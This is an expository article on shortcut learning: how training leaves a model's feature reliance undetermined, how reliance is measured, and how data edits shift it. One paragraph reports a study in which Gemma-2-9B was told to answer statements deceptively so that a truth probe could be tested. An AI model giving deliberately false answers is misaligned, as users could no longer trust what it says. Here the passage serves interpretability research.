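# How developers shape which features an opaque model relies on, and what this tells them about its basis

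## Features, shortcuts and the developer's means of control

A neural network is a computer program that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output. Developers collect examples and run a training procedure, which automatically adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Anyone with the finished file can read the weights, but a list of millions of numbers does not show them why the network gave one answer and not another. In this sense the network is an opaque model.

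An opaque model's outputs still depend on something in the input. A feature is any property of the input that an output may depend on, such as a shape, a background or a word. Developers care which features a model relies on because a model can be right for a reason that later stops holding. They can influence which features it uses in several ways, but a developer may succeed in pushing a model away from one feature and still not know what it relies on instead.

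### Training by average error

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model that classifies knee radiographs as "arthritis" or "no arthritis". The engineer does not know that the model detects arthritis from a hospital tag on the film.

To train the classifier, the developer gathers n radiographs x₁, …, xₙ, each with a label y from a doctor. For any setting θ of the weights, the model assigns each radiograph a probability of arthritis. A loss function ℓ turns the mismatch between that probability and the doctor's label into a number, which is close to zero when the model gives the right label a high probability and large when the model is confidently wrong. Training searches for the weights with the smallest average loss:

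θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) · [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

The computer takes a small batch of radiographs, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves all the weights slightly that way, and repeats. This is called empirical risk minimisation, and *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the standard training procedure.

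The formula includes only the images, the labels and the loss. It has no term for the width of the joint space or for a hospital's stamp on the film. If one hospital stamps its films and treated most of the arthritic patients in the collection, weights that respond to the stamp lower the average loss, and so do weights that respond to a narrowed joint. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, explains that models often come to rely on the stamp because it may be easier to learn or less noisy in the data than the medical sign.

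The narrowed joint is the core feature, the one the developer wants the model to use because it stays tied to the right answer in deployment. The tag is a shortcut (many papers say "spurious feature"), which predicts the answer in the training data but may not do so later. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) formally defines a shortcut as a feature that adds information about the answer beyond the core feature during training but not in deployment. Which feature counts as core depends on the task. For an archivist sorting films by hospital, the tag would be the core feature and the knee a distraction. The model's basis is all the features it relies on for the task and how heavily it relies on each.

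Ordinary testing does not reveal the difference. Developers usually hold back a random part of their data and check the model on it, but the tag predicts arthritis in the held-back films just as well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a toy task in which a network must tell stars from moons. It could use the object's shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or the location, since stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left. All three rules pass a test on similar images. The network had learned location, but this became clear only when the experimenters moved the objects and its accuracy fell to guessing. They also describe a real case similar to the tag, in which a pneumonia classifier had learned to recognise hospitals.

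This problem also occurs outside images. Tanaka and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching those values cannot change which one does better. Yet stretching them cut the model's R², the share of variation it accounts for, from 0.85 to 0.23. A model given only features that stretching does not change scored 0.45 both before and after stretching.

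### Measuring reliance

Reliance on a feature is the share of inputs whose prediction changes when that one feature changes and everything else stays as it was. For the tag:

reliance on the tag = (number of films whose output changes when only the tag changes) ÷ (number of films)

A hypothetical model grades the narrowing of the joint from 0 to 5, adds 3 points if it finds the tag, and outputs "arthritis" if the total is 5 or more. A developer runs ten films without the tag through the model, then the same ten with the tag pasted on.

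| Narrowing grade | Films | Output without tag | Output with tag | Outputs that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | no arthritis | no arthritis | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | no arthritis | no arthritis | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | no arthritis | arthritis | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | no arthritis | arthritis | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | no arthritis | arthritis | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | arthritis | arthritis | 0 |

Four of ten outputs change, so reliance on the tag is 0.4. Adebayo and colleagues use a similar measure called the spurious score, which leaves out films that the model already assigns to the tag's class, because adding the tag cannot push those any further. Here that removes the two films of grade 5, so the score is four out of eight, or 0.5. In their experiments, they count a model as relying on the signal if its score is above 0.85.

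The figure depends on both the model and the inputs. If the ten films had included only clear cases, with grades of 0, 1 and 5, the same model would have shown a reliance of zero. The figure also depends on the values of the other features. Setting every grade to 0 changes two of the ten outputs when no film has a tag and six when every film has one.

Reliance is harder to detect when several shortcuts carry the same information. A model might base its output on the majority of three marks on the film (a tag, a border and a typeface). If the three always agree, changing any one of them leaves a majority of two, so no output changes. Reliance on each mark is then zero, although the marks together determine every output. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports this problem in a real network that learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight added marks. A test that counted changed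 answers found none of the marks in three of five training runs, whereas a test that measured how far the score behind the answer moved found all eight. Some studies therefore report how much an output changes as well as how often.

### Information that is present but not used

A model can contain information about a feature without relying on it. Any network that processes the whole film is likely to carry some trace of the tag in its early stages, because the tag alters the pixels. Researchers look for such traces with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the network's internal numbers. If the probe can identify from these numbers which hospital took the film, the network contains that information, but this doesn't show whether the diagnosis would change without it.

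Medical studies have encountered the difference between encoding a feature and relying on it. Probes in *SHORTKIT-ML*, a comparison of shortcut detectors, recovered the patient's sex from most of the chest X-ray representations tested, but this does not show whether any diagnosis depended on sex. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* separates how strongly a model encodes a patient attribute from whether stronger encoding goes along with less fair results.

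Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a model relies on the information a probe can read from it. They told a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False", and took an existing probe that reads truth from its internal activity. They then split that activity into components and ranked them twice, by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 components appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing components that ranked highly on both flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The study is small, with one model and one task, and on statements not used for the ranking the first two figures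 were closer, at about 12% and 8.5%. The results therefore don't show that the components only the probe ranked highly have no effect. They do suggest that a successful probe is weak evidence that a model relies on a feature, and that changing the feature and watching the output gives much better evidence.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Many experiments on shortcuts use the same set of pictures, called Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water or forest. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, so the background is a shortcut and the bird itself is the core feature. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Sagawa and colleagues give the total, 4,795 training images, and the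 size of the smallest group; the other sizes below are approximate and based on the 95% rule.

| Group | Training images | Does the background point to the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | about 3,500 | yes |
| Waterbird on water | about 1,060 | yes |
| Landbird on water | about 180 | no |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | no |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough examples to measure accuracy on the combinations that are rare in training. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four groups' accuracies. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinarily trained model had 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. The average is so much higher because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a model could get every one of them wrong and lose little more than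 one point of average accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy is an indirect sign of reliance. A model may also do badly on a group because it saw only 56 examples of it, and the training settings greatly affect the result. With the same data and the same average-loss objective, Sagawa and colleagues got 6.7% after a single pass through the images, while Alavi, with different settings, reports 74.1%. Comparing the same kind of bird on the two backgrounds is more informative. The best test is to paste the same bird onto both backgrounds and count the changed answers, which the construction of the dataset allows.

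The Waterbirds images are artificial composites, which limits what they can show about newer systems. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that all the multimodal language models it examined (models that answer questions about images) did worse when the background was misleading, although nobody had deliberately trained them on Waterbirds. It also warns that the images' odd look may cause some of the errors.

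### Four means of control

Developers can change the data by collecting, removing or editing examples so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label, for instance by cropping the tags off the films. They can change the training method, such as by minimising the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. They can test adversarially, by building stress tests that a model using a suspected shortcut will fail or by searching for inputs on which it errs, and then train on the failures. They can also retrain after checking the model with an attribution method, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. If the tag scores highly, and the scores are accurate, the developer can correct the model and check again.

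The network's design also affects which features it relies on. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used the location shortcut in their stars-and-moons task.

### Three claims about a model's basis

After using one or more of these means, a developer might want to say any of the following, where F and G are different features.

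1. The model uses F.
2. The model does not use G.
3. F and nothing else is the model's basis.

The claim "the model uses F" is the easiest to support. It is true if changing F changes the output for some inputs, so one pair of radiographs that differ only in the joint space can establish it. Such a pair is difficult to make because a clumsy edit may also alter the rest of the image.

The claim that a model does not use G covers every input the model will meet, but a developer can test only some of them. If changing the tag on 300 randomly chosen films never changes the model's output, the developer can be 95% confident that the model relies on the tag for less than about 1% of films of that kind. This bound is useful, but it does not rule out all reliance on the tag, and it does not apply to other kinds of film. The edits may also fail to change the feature being tested. When Alavi used image-editing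 software to change the backgrounds of pictures automatically, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had switched the background. If an edit changes nothing, an unchanged output is no evidence that the model ignores the background. Even when every edit works, the test can miss a shortcut if other shortcuts are enough to keep the output the same, as with the three marks that vote.

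Showing that F is the model's only basis requires the same negative result for every other feature, including features that nobody has thought of. Testing shortcuts one at a time is not enough, because they can stand in for one another, and twenty suspected marks allow more than a million combinations. Adebayo and colleagues call a model "normal" when its spurious score is below 0.1 for three signals chosen in advance, so a "normal" model may still rely on other signals. Alavi's statistical guarantee on a model's error also covers only the kinds of edit used in the test. He argues that no method that only observes data could do better, because two different causal arrangements can produce identical data and still differ once a shortcut reverses.

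Different kinds of evidence bear on different claims. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, and it can show that a certain kind of data will never settle a claim, but someone must still check whether a given network meets those assumptions. Controlled experiments often use a planted feature, a shortcut that the experimenters put into the model on purpose. Because they know the true answer, they can measure how far a means of control lowers reliance on G. In blind tests, the people looking for the planted feature are not told what it is. These tests matter most for the claim "nothing else", because a developer who makes it must be able to find features that nobody has listed. Observation of real systems can show that shortcuts occur and persist outside the laboratory, but there is usually no known answer to check against. Philosophical argument can clarify what knowing a model's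 basis would require, and whether having shaped a model is any reason to think one knows its basis.

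## Theory: what training data leave undecided

Without further assumptions, a developer who wants a model to use the core feature cannot identify that feature from a dataset of inputs and labels, however large. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that such data do not determine which features will keep their relation to the label when conditions change.

### Two causal accounts of the same data

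Take two features, F and G, and a label, each with the value +1 or −1. Each feature matches the label in 90% of cases. The matches are independent given the label, so F is no more likely to match when G does. In 1,000 cases, the expected counts are:

| F matches the label | G matches the label | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 810 |
| yes | no | 90 |
| no | yes | 90 |
| no | no | 10 |

At least two causal processes produce this table. In account F, the feature F influences the label and the label influences G. A coin toss sets F, F is copied into the label nine times out of ten, and the label is then copied into G nine times out of ten. In account G, the two features swap places. Both accounts produce exactly the same frequencies, but they differ in which feature will keep predicting the label. If account F is true, F still predicts the label when something interferes with G, so F is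 the core feature and G is a shortcut. If account G is true, these roles are reversed.

Suppose the shortcut matches the label in only 10% of cases after deployment. A model that copies F is then right 90% of the time under account F and 10% of the time under account G. Alavi gives a short proof that a more complicated model can't avoid this problem. When the core feature matches the label and the shortcut does not, the possible inputs are (F = +1, G = −1) and (F = −1, G = +1) under both accounts, but each input has opposite labels under the two accounts. Any answer that is right under one account is therefore wrong under the other, so a model's two accuracies on these cases always add up to 100%.

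Lin and colleagues' theorem is more general. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label. They show that for any distribution of inputs and labels that comes from a causal process of this kind, another process gives the same distribution but has different invariant features, including at least one that was a shortcut in the first process. People can often still tell invariant features from shortcuts because they know things that are not in the data. A radiologist is confident that the joint space will keep indicating arthritis and the hospital tag will not, but she knows this from medicine, not from the frequencies in the collection.

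The theorem means that a developer can't determine from the training data alone which feature a model ought to rely on. The developer can still find out which feature a particular model does rely on by editing its inputs.

Lin and colleagues also tested this with pictures of handwritten digits coloured red or green. They made two datasets in which shape matched the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time, averaged over two sources of data. Shape was the core feature in one dataset and colour in the other. In the test images, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

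| Training method | Told which source each image came from? | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from failures gives more weight to examples that a first, simpler model gets wrong. Environment inference infers the sources from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained model. Each method that works without source labels does badly on one of the two datasets. Ordinary training does well when colour is core only because colour is the stronger predictor in both datasets. Environment inference looks successful if one tests it only on the first dataset, the one researchers commonly use. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that support the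 same prediction rule in every source, does reasonably well on both, but it uses source labels.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

In the example with F and G, a model that copies F and a model that copies G both score 90% on held-out data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data. They looked for this in practice by training the same network on the same data several times, changing only small details, usually the random seed, which determines random choices such as the initial weights.

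In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to its accuracy on images corrupted in such ways. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, two copies gave different answers to 50.9% of the images, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet images from the same classes. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because the models make many more errors on ObjectNet and so have more opportunities to differ.

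D'Amour and colleagues measured how much models relied on a specific shortcut, the association between gender and profession. They trained five copies of the language model BERT from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They then checked whether the models rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as closer to the same sentence about a woman or about a man, and compared the results with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The models' scores on the task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations and the employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5% and the equivalent correlation from 0.26 to 0.51.

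These models are from 2020 and small by current standards, so the sizes of these gaps may not apply to newer models. But the experiments show that a developer can know the data, the network design and the training method exactly and still not know how much the resulting model relies on a shortcut. A stress test on one trained model is therefore weak evidence about the next one from the same pipeline.

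### Why gradient descent can lead to a shortcut

Besides chance, the training objective influences which features a model ends up using. When the core feature is imperfect, minimising the average loss rewards the use of shortcuts. In the example with F and G, the best model that uses F alone has an average logarithmic loss of 0.33. The best model that uses both features is no more accurate, at 90%, but its loss is 0.18 because it can be more confident when they agree.

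Margins partly explain why a model would use a shortcut even when the core feature predicts every label perfectly. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and predicts a label from the sign of the total. The margin of an example is how far its total lies on the correct side of zero. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logarithmic loss can keep reducing the loss by making the weights larger. As it does so, the relative sizes of the weights approach those of the max-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible for a given overall size of the weights.

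Suppose the core feature has the values +1 and −1, the shortcut has the values +2 and −2, and the signs of both always match the label in training. A model that uses only the core needs a weight of 1 to reach a margin of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. The max-margin solution puts a weight of 0.2 on the core and 0.4 on the shortcut. This gives the same margin, 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1, with a sum of squared weights of only 0.2. If the shortcut later points the wrong way, the total becomes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and the answer is wrong, even though the core alone would have given the right one.

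*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves that, in a linear task where the core feature determines the label and the shortcut does not, ordinary training still gives a model that depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. A model with equal margins on all examples depends only on the core feature in this task, because using the shortcut would make the margins larger on examples where the shortcut is right than on those where it is wrong. This suggests that changing the training objective can reduce reliance on the shortcut even when the data stay the same.

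Another part of the explanation is that networks often learn simple features first. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this for a small nonlinear network. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label on its own. The third number is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction λ of cases, and the remaining numbers are noise.

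The proof follows the weights of a two-layer network during training. Early on, the shortcut weights and the core weights both grow at a rate proportional to their size. The shortcut weights also get a steady extra push from the start, because the third number predicts the label by itself. The corresponding push on the core weights is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, apart from logarithmic terms. The network soon predicts almost entirely from the shortcut. Most training examples then have a low loss and hardly change the weights, so the core weights almost stop growing. For large d, the trained network is right on nearly all inputs where the shortcut matches the label and wrong on nearly all the others. This takes roughly as much training as the network would need to learn the XOR rule without the shortcut.

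The theorem has strong assumptions. As d grows, the fraction of exceptions λ must shrink faster than 1/log d. The network has only two layers, starts with small weights, and is trained on a large batch of fresh examples at every step. The data contain only one core feature and one shortcut. The condition on λ matters a great deal. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept λ fixed and large enough in simulations, the network learned the XOR rule later in training. Some of its neurons then responded to the core feature and others to the shortcut, which the network never fully unlearned.

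They also analyse a simplified version with a single neuron, in which the core weight grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and about 0.09 when 1% are. If the core weight starts at 0.01, it takes nearly five times as long to overtake the shortcut with 1% exceptions as with 10%. A network can therefore learn the core feature eventually even when exceptions are rare, but a developer who stops training early may get a model that relies mainly on the shortcut.

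### How several shortcuts add up

Real data usually contain more than one shortcut, and a developer may know about only some of them. Alavi analyses this case in a simplified linear model. The core feature and the shortcuts each match the label with a fixed probability, independently of one another once the label is known. With unlimited data, logistic regression (a linear classifier trained on the logarithmic loss) gives each feature an influence equal to its log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that the feature matches the label.

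If the core feature is right, the model's margin is the core's log-odds, plus the log-odds of every shortcut that points to the right answer, minus the log-odds of every shortcut that points to the wrong one. The model is correct if this margin is above zero. Neutralising a shortcut means training on edited inputs in which its value is random, which removes its term from the sum.

Suppose the core matches the label in 90% of cases (log-odds 2.20), shortcut A in 95% (2.94) and shortcut B in 92% (2.44).

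| Which shortcuts mislead | Nothing neutralised | A neutralised | A and B neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.58 | 4.64 | 2.20 |
| Only A | 1.70 | 4.64 | 2.20 |
| Only B | 2.70 | −0.24 | 2.20 |
| Both | −3.18 | −0.24 | 2.20 |

When only B misleads, the original model is right because the core and A together outweigh B (2.20 + 2.94 − 2.44 = 2.70). Once the developer neutralises A, the model is wrong because the core alone does not outweigh B (2.20 − 2.44 = −0.24). The worst margin over all four groups still improves, from −3.18 to −0.24.

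Alavi proves that this holds generally in his model. Neutralising another shortcut always raises the worst margin and never lowers worst-group accuracy. It turns a group from right to wrong exactly when the shortcut was helping that group and the group's margin was no larger than the shortcut's log-odds. Researchers had already seen that mitigating one shortcut increased reliance on another in UrbanCars, a set of composite car pictures, and called this the Whac-a-Mole effect.

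In this example the improvement in the worst margin isn't much use to the developer. Worst-group accuracy is zero before and after, since the model still gets every input wrong when both shortcuts mislead. Among inputs like the training data whose core feature is right, the model's error rate rises from 0.4% to 8%, because B misleads much more often than A and B mislead at the same time. A developer who didn't know about B would have successfully removed A but made the model worse on ordinary data.

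Developers don't always have to neutralise every shortcut to get all groups right. The core's log-odds only have to exceed the combined log-odds of the remaining shortcuts. If the core matched the label in 95% of cases, neutralising A would be enough, because the core's log-odds of 2.94 would exceed B's 2.44. The model would then be right in every group where the core is right, while still relying on B. Good worst-group accuracy therefore does not show that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

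### Edits that change the core by mistake

Developers often use one program to edit a suspected shortcut and another to check that the edit left the core feature unchanged. The second program sometimes accepts an edit that changed the core feature, and the edited example keeps its old label. For example, if an edit mistakenly turns a waterbird into a landbird but the label remains "waterbird", the training data now contain evidence against using the bird to predict the label.

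In Alavi's logistic model, such errors lower the rate at which the core appears to match the label. If the true rate is p and a fraction δ of the edited inputs have this fault, the rate falls to p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ. All groups stay correct as long as δ is below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

where R is the combined log-odds of the shortcuts that remain and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Take the case with a 95% core, where A is neutralised and B remains. Then σ(R) is 0.92 and δ* is 0.03/0.90, or about 3.3%. At that error rate the core appears to match the label in only 92% of cases, the same as B. If the developer neutralises B as well, R is zero and the tolerance rises to 50%. Partial correction therefore requires a much more accurate checker than full correction.

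The result is worse when the remaining shortcuts have no exceptions in training. One faulty edit can then make the max-margin solution give the core no weight, provided that the data also contain a correct edit with the opposite values of the neutralised shortcuts. Any weight on the core would help with one of these two examples and hurt the other, whereas the remaining shortcuts fit both. In a simulation with 1,000 training points, a single faulty edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. One genuine example in which a remaining shortcut fails gives the core some weight again. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also makes the model less fragile.

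### Tests on simulated data and deep networks

The additive rule is very accurate on simulated data that fit the assumptions. Alavi compared it with fitted models on 7,680 group evaluations, and they disagreed on 0.39%, all of them near-ties. But the rule assumes that the developer edits every training input. When Alavi edited only half of them, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

He then trained a ResNet-18 network to tell cats from dogs in pictures to which he had added four marks: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each mark matched the label in 95% of cases. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on similar pictures and 0.0% on the worst group. With all four marks neutralised, worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% possible from the animals alone.

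Alavi neutralised the marks in every possible combination and measured how neutralising each additional mark changed accuracy in each group. Of the 512 changes, 72.5% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of the significant ones went in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when the newly neutralised mark had been helping a group in which another mark still misled the model. In a further test with eight marks, neutralising four reduced accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures in which only the other four misled the model.

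Some of the theory's predictions failed. Neutralising one more mark shouldn't affect a group whose misleading marks are already neutralised, but these groups lost 8.5 points. Alavi attributes this loss to the weakness of the core, saying that the extra mark had been correcting errors the network made about the animal. Faulty edits also had a more gradual effect than predicted, without the sharp threshold of the linear model. With all marks neutralised, a fault rate of 30% lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.3% to 54.7%.

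Alavi also tested a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Neutralising the background slightly lowered accuracy on pictures in which only the watermark was misleading, from 97.3% to 93.5%. Neutralising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures in which only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background neutralised, 85.8% with the watermark neutralised and 98.2% with both. Faulty edits did more damage, with a fault rate of 5% cutting worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was neutralised. Alavi's preregistered tolerances for this experiment were too high. He got a better match by allowing for the unequal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, but he worked out that correction after seeing the failure.

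The linear theory therefore seems to predict the direction of these effects in deep networks well, but not their size. The tests also favour the theory in some ways, because the experimenter chose the shortcuts, could edit them exactly and made them match the label independently of one another, which may not be true of shortcuts in ordinary data. The work is a preprint, and Alavi states that AI tools helped to draft the proofs, which he reviewed and checked numerically. The basic additive rule takes only a few lines to derive, so the main uncertainty is how well its assumptions describe real data.

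### Assumptions that would let data decide

Knowing where each example came from can help a developer choose between F and G. Suppose half the cases come from each of two hospitals. F matches the label in 90% of cases at both, while G matches it in 95% at one and 85% at the other. The pooled table is the same as before, but the separate tables show that only G's relation to the label varies. If the developer assumes that the core is stable across hospitals and that every shortcut varies, they can now identify F as the core.

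Lin and colleagues set two conditions on any additional information, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. First, once the core feature is known, the information must not help predict the label. Second, for every shortcut, there must be a way to use the information to divide the data so that the shortcut's relation to the label differs between the parts. They prove that their method identifies the core features when both conditions and some technical assumptions hold, and that it fails if either condition is not met.

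Both conditions can fail in practice. If one hospital sees more patients with arthritis for reasons that do not show in the joint space, the hospital carries information about the label, and the method may reject the true core feature. If all hospitals use the same tag in the same way, the tag is stable everywhere and the method may accept it. A developer can't avoid the problem by inferring the groups from the inputs and labels, because Lin and colleagues show that groupings which can encode the label violate the requirement on the core. To conclude that the conditions hold, a developer needs some knowledge of how the data arose.

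The choice of additional information made a large difference in their experiment with photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognise smiling, and gender was the shortcut. In the worst test setting, ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy. Their method reached the same accuracy with one additional attribute of each face, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. It never received the gender labels. Invariant risk minimisation, which did receive them, reached 75.0%.

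A developer can also assume something about how networks learn, for instance that they learn shortcuts before core features. The XOR proof supports that assumption in one setting, but a similar assumption was wrong for the coloured digits when colour was the core feature, and environment inference fell to 17.8%. Developers can also edit the inputs, but a developer who edits the background and keeps the label is assuming that the background is not part of the core. Lin and colleagues' guarantees cover the selection of separate features and linear combinations of them. In 2022 they described finding a guarantee for general nonlinear networks as an open problem, even for invariant risk minimisation with the true source of every example.

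## Experiments that change the training data

A developer who knows which feature is the shortcut can change the training data without changing the training method. They can remove the feature, make its value unrelated to the label, or add pairs of examples that differ only in what determines the label. Each of these is harder when the data contain several shortcuts.

### Withholding a feature

The simplest approach is to remove the feature from the input, by deleting a column from a table or masking part of an image. This works only if the remaining inputs carry no information about the feature. Often some of them do, and these are called proxies. *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls* (Matthews, 2019) gives the examples of postcodes, which can be a proxy for race, and magazine subscriptions, which can be a proxy for race or gender. Amazon scrapped a recruiting program that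 marked down graduates of women's colleges and CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", both of which are proxies for gender.

After a developer deletes a feature from the training data, a model can rely on a proxy for it. In a hypothetical case, past managers scored job applicants on skill and then gave every man 2 extra points. Half of the applicants are men, skill doesn't vary with gender, and a certain sports club appears on 80% of men's CVs and 20% of women's. A developer deletes the gender column and fits a linear regression to the old scores. The regression gives the club a weight of 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 points, because 80% of the applicants who list it are men, compared with 20% of those who don't. The model therefore still scores men 1.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.72 points higher than women on average.

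If the developer keeps the gender column, the regression gives gender the full 2 points and the club nothing. The developer can then remove the gap by entering the same gender for every applicant. In a talk that Matthews describes, the machine-learning researcher Rich Caruana recommends training with the sensitive feature and then removing what the model learned from it. He warns that deleting the column first makes the remaining bias harder to detect and correct. But his method works only if the developer can find what the model learned from the feature, and European data-protection rules may make it difficult to use the column at all.

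Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which have no separate field for race. Human experts are generally thought unable to do this. The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Networks trained on one of three large chest X-ray collections and tested on another reached an AUC of about 0.96 to 0.98 for Black patients, so it is unlikely that they relied on something specific to one collection, such as a hospital's tag on its images.

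They then looked for a proxy that could account for the result, and for a way to remove the information.

| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, tested on the same collection | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnosis and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays with bone-density information removed | 0.94–0.96 |
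| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| X-rays with the regions marked by an attribution method covered | 0.67 or more |

None of the named proxies was nearly as informative about race as the image itself. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was nearly as informative as the whole, and even a 4 × 4 pixel version gave better results than guessing. A developer who wanted to hide race would therefore not know which part of the X-ray to mask.

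However, Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks to find race, so the experiment shows that a diagnostic model could recover race from an X-ray, but not that any diagnostic model relies on it. Disease may also matter more than the diagnoses-only test suggests, since they report an AUC of only 0.75 for a model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases.

How much information survives also depends on the kind of input. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but predicted race less well. The race predictions did not carry over well to other institutions and seemed to come from known differences between the patient groups. But Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity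 from vital signs alone, a far simpler input than an image. Developers therefore have to test whether withholding a feature worked, and for that they need a record of the feature, even if the model never receives it.

### Breaking the link between a feature and the label

Developers can also leave a feature in the input but make it useless for predicting the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that come from sampling, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds, from correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. A more representative sample would remove the first correlation. It would still show most waterbirds near water, so the developer has to seek out or construct exceptions to remove the second.

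Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, constructed such exceptions for texture, the fine surface pattern of an object. They began by measuring how much convolutional networks preferred it to shape. Using style transfer, a technique that keeps the outlines of one picture and gives it the surface patterns of another, they made 1,280 test images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

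shape share = (answers that match the shape) ÷ (answers that match the shape or the texture)

The shape share was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434, so the new texture carried no information about the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape share of 81%. They had made the test images with a different style-transfer method, so the increase was not simply due to the network learning one program's artefacts.

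They also checked that repainting removed the information in small patches. A network that sees only patches of 9 × 9 pixels put the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary images, but when it was trained on repainted images, it did so for only 10.0% of them. The full ResNet-50's accuracy fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

The change had drawbacks, which depended on how they mixed the two kinds of image. In the table below, corruption error summarises a model's errors on images damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur and weather effects, and a lower score is better.

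| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then fine-tuning on ordinary images | 76.7% | 73.8 |

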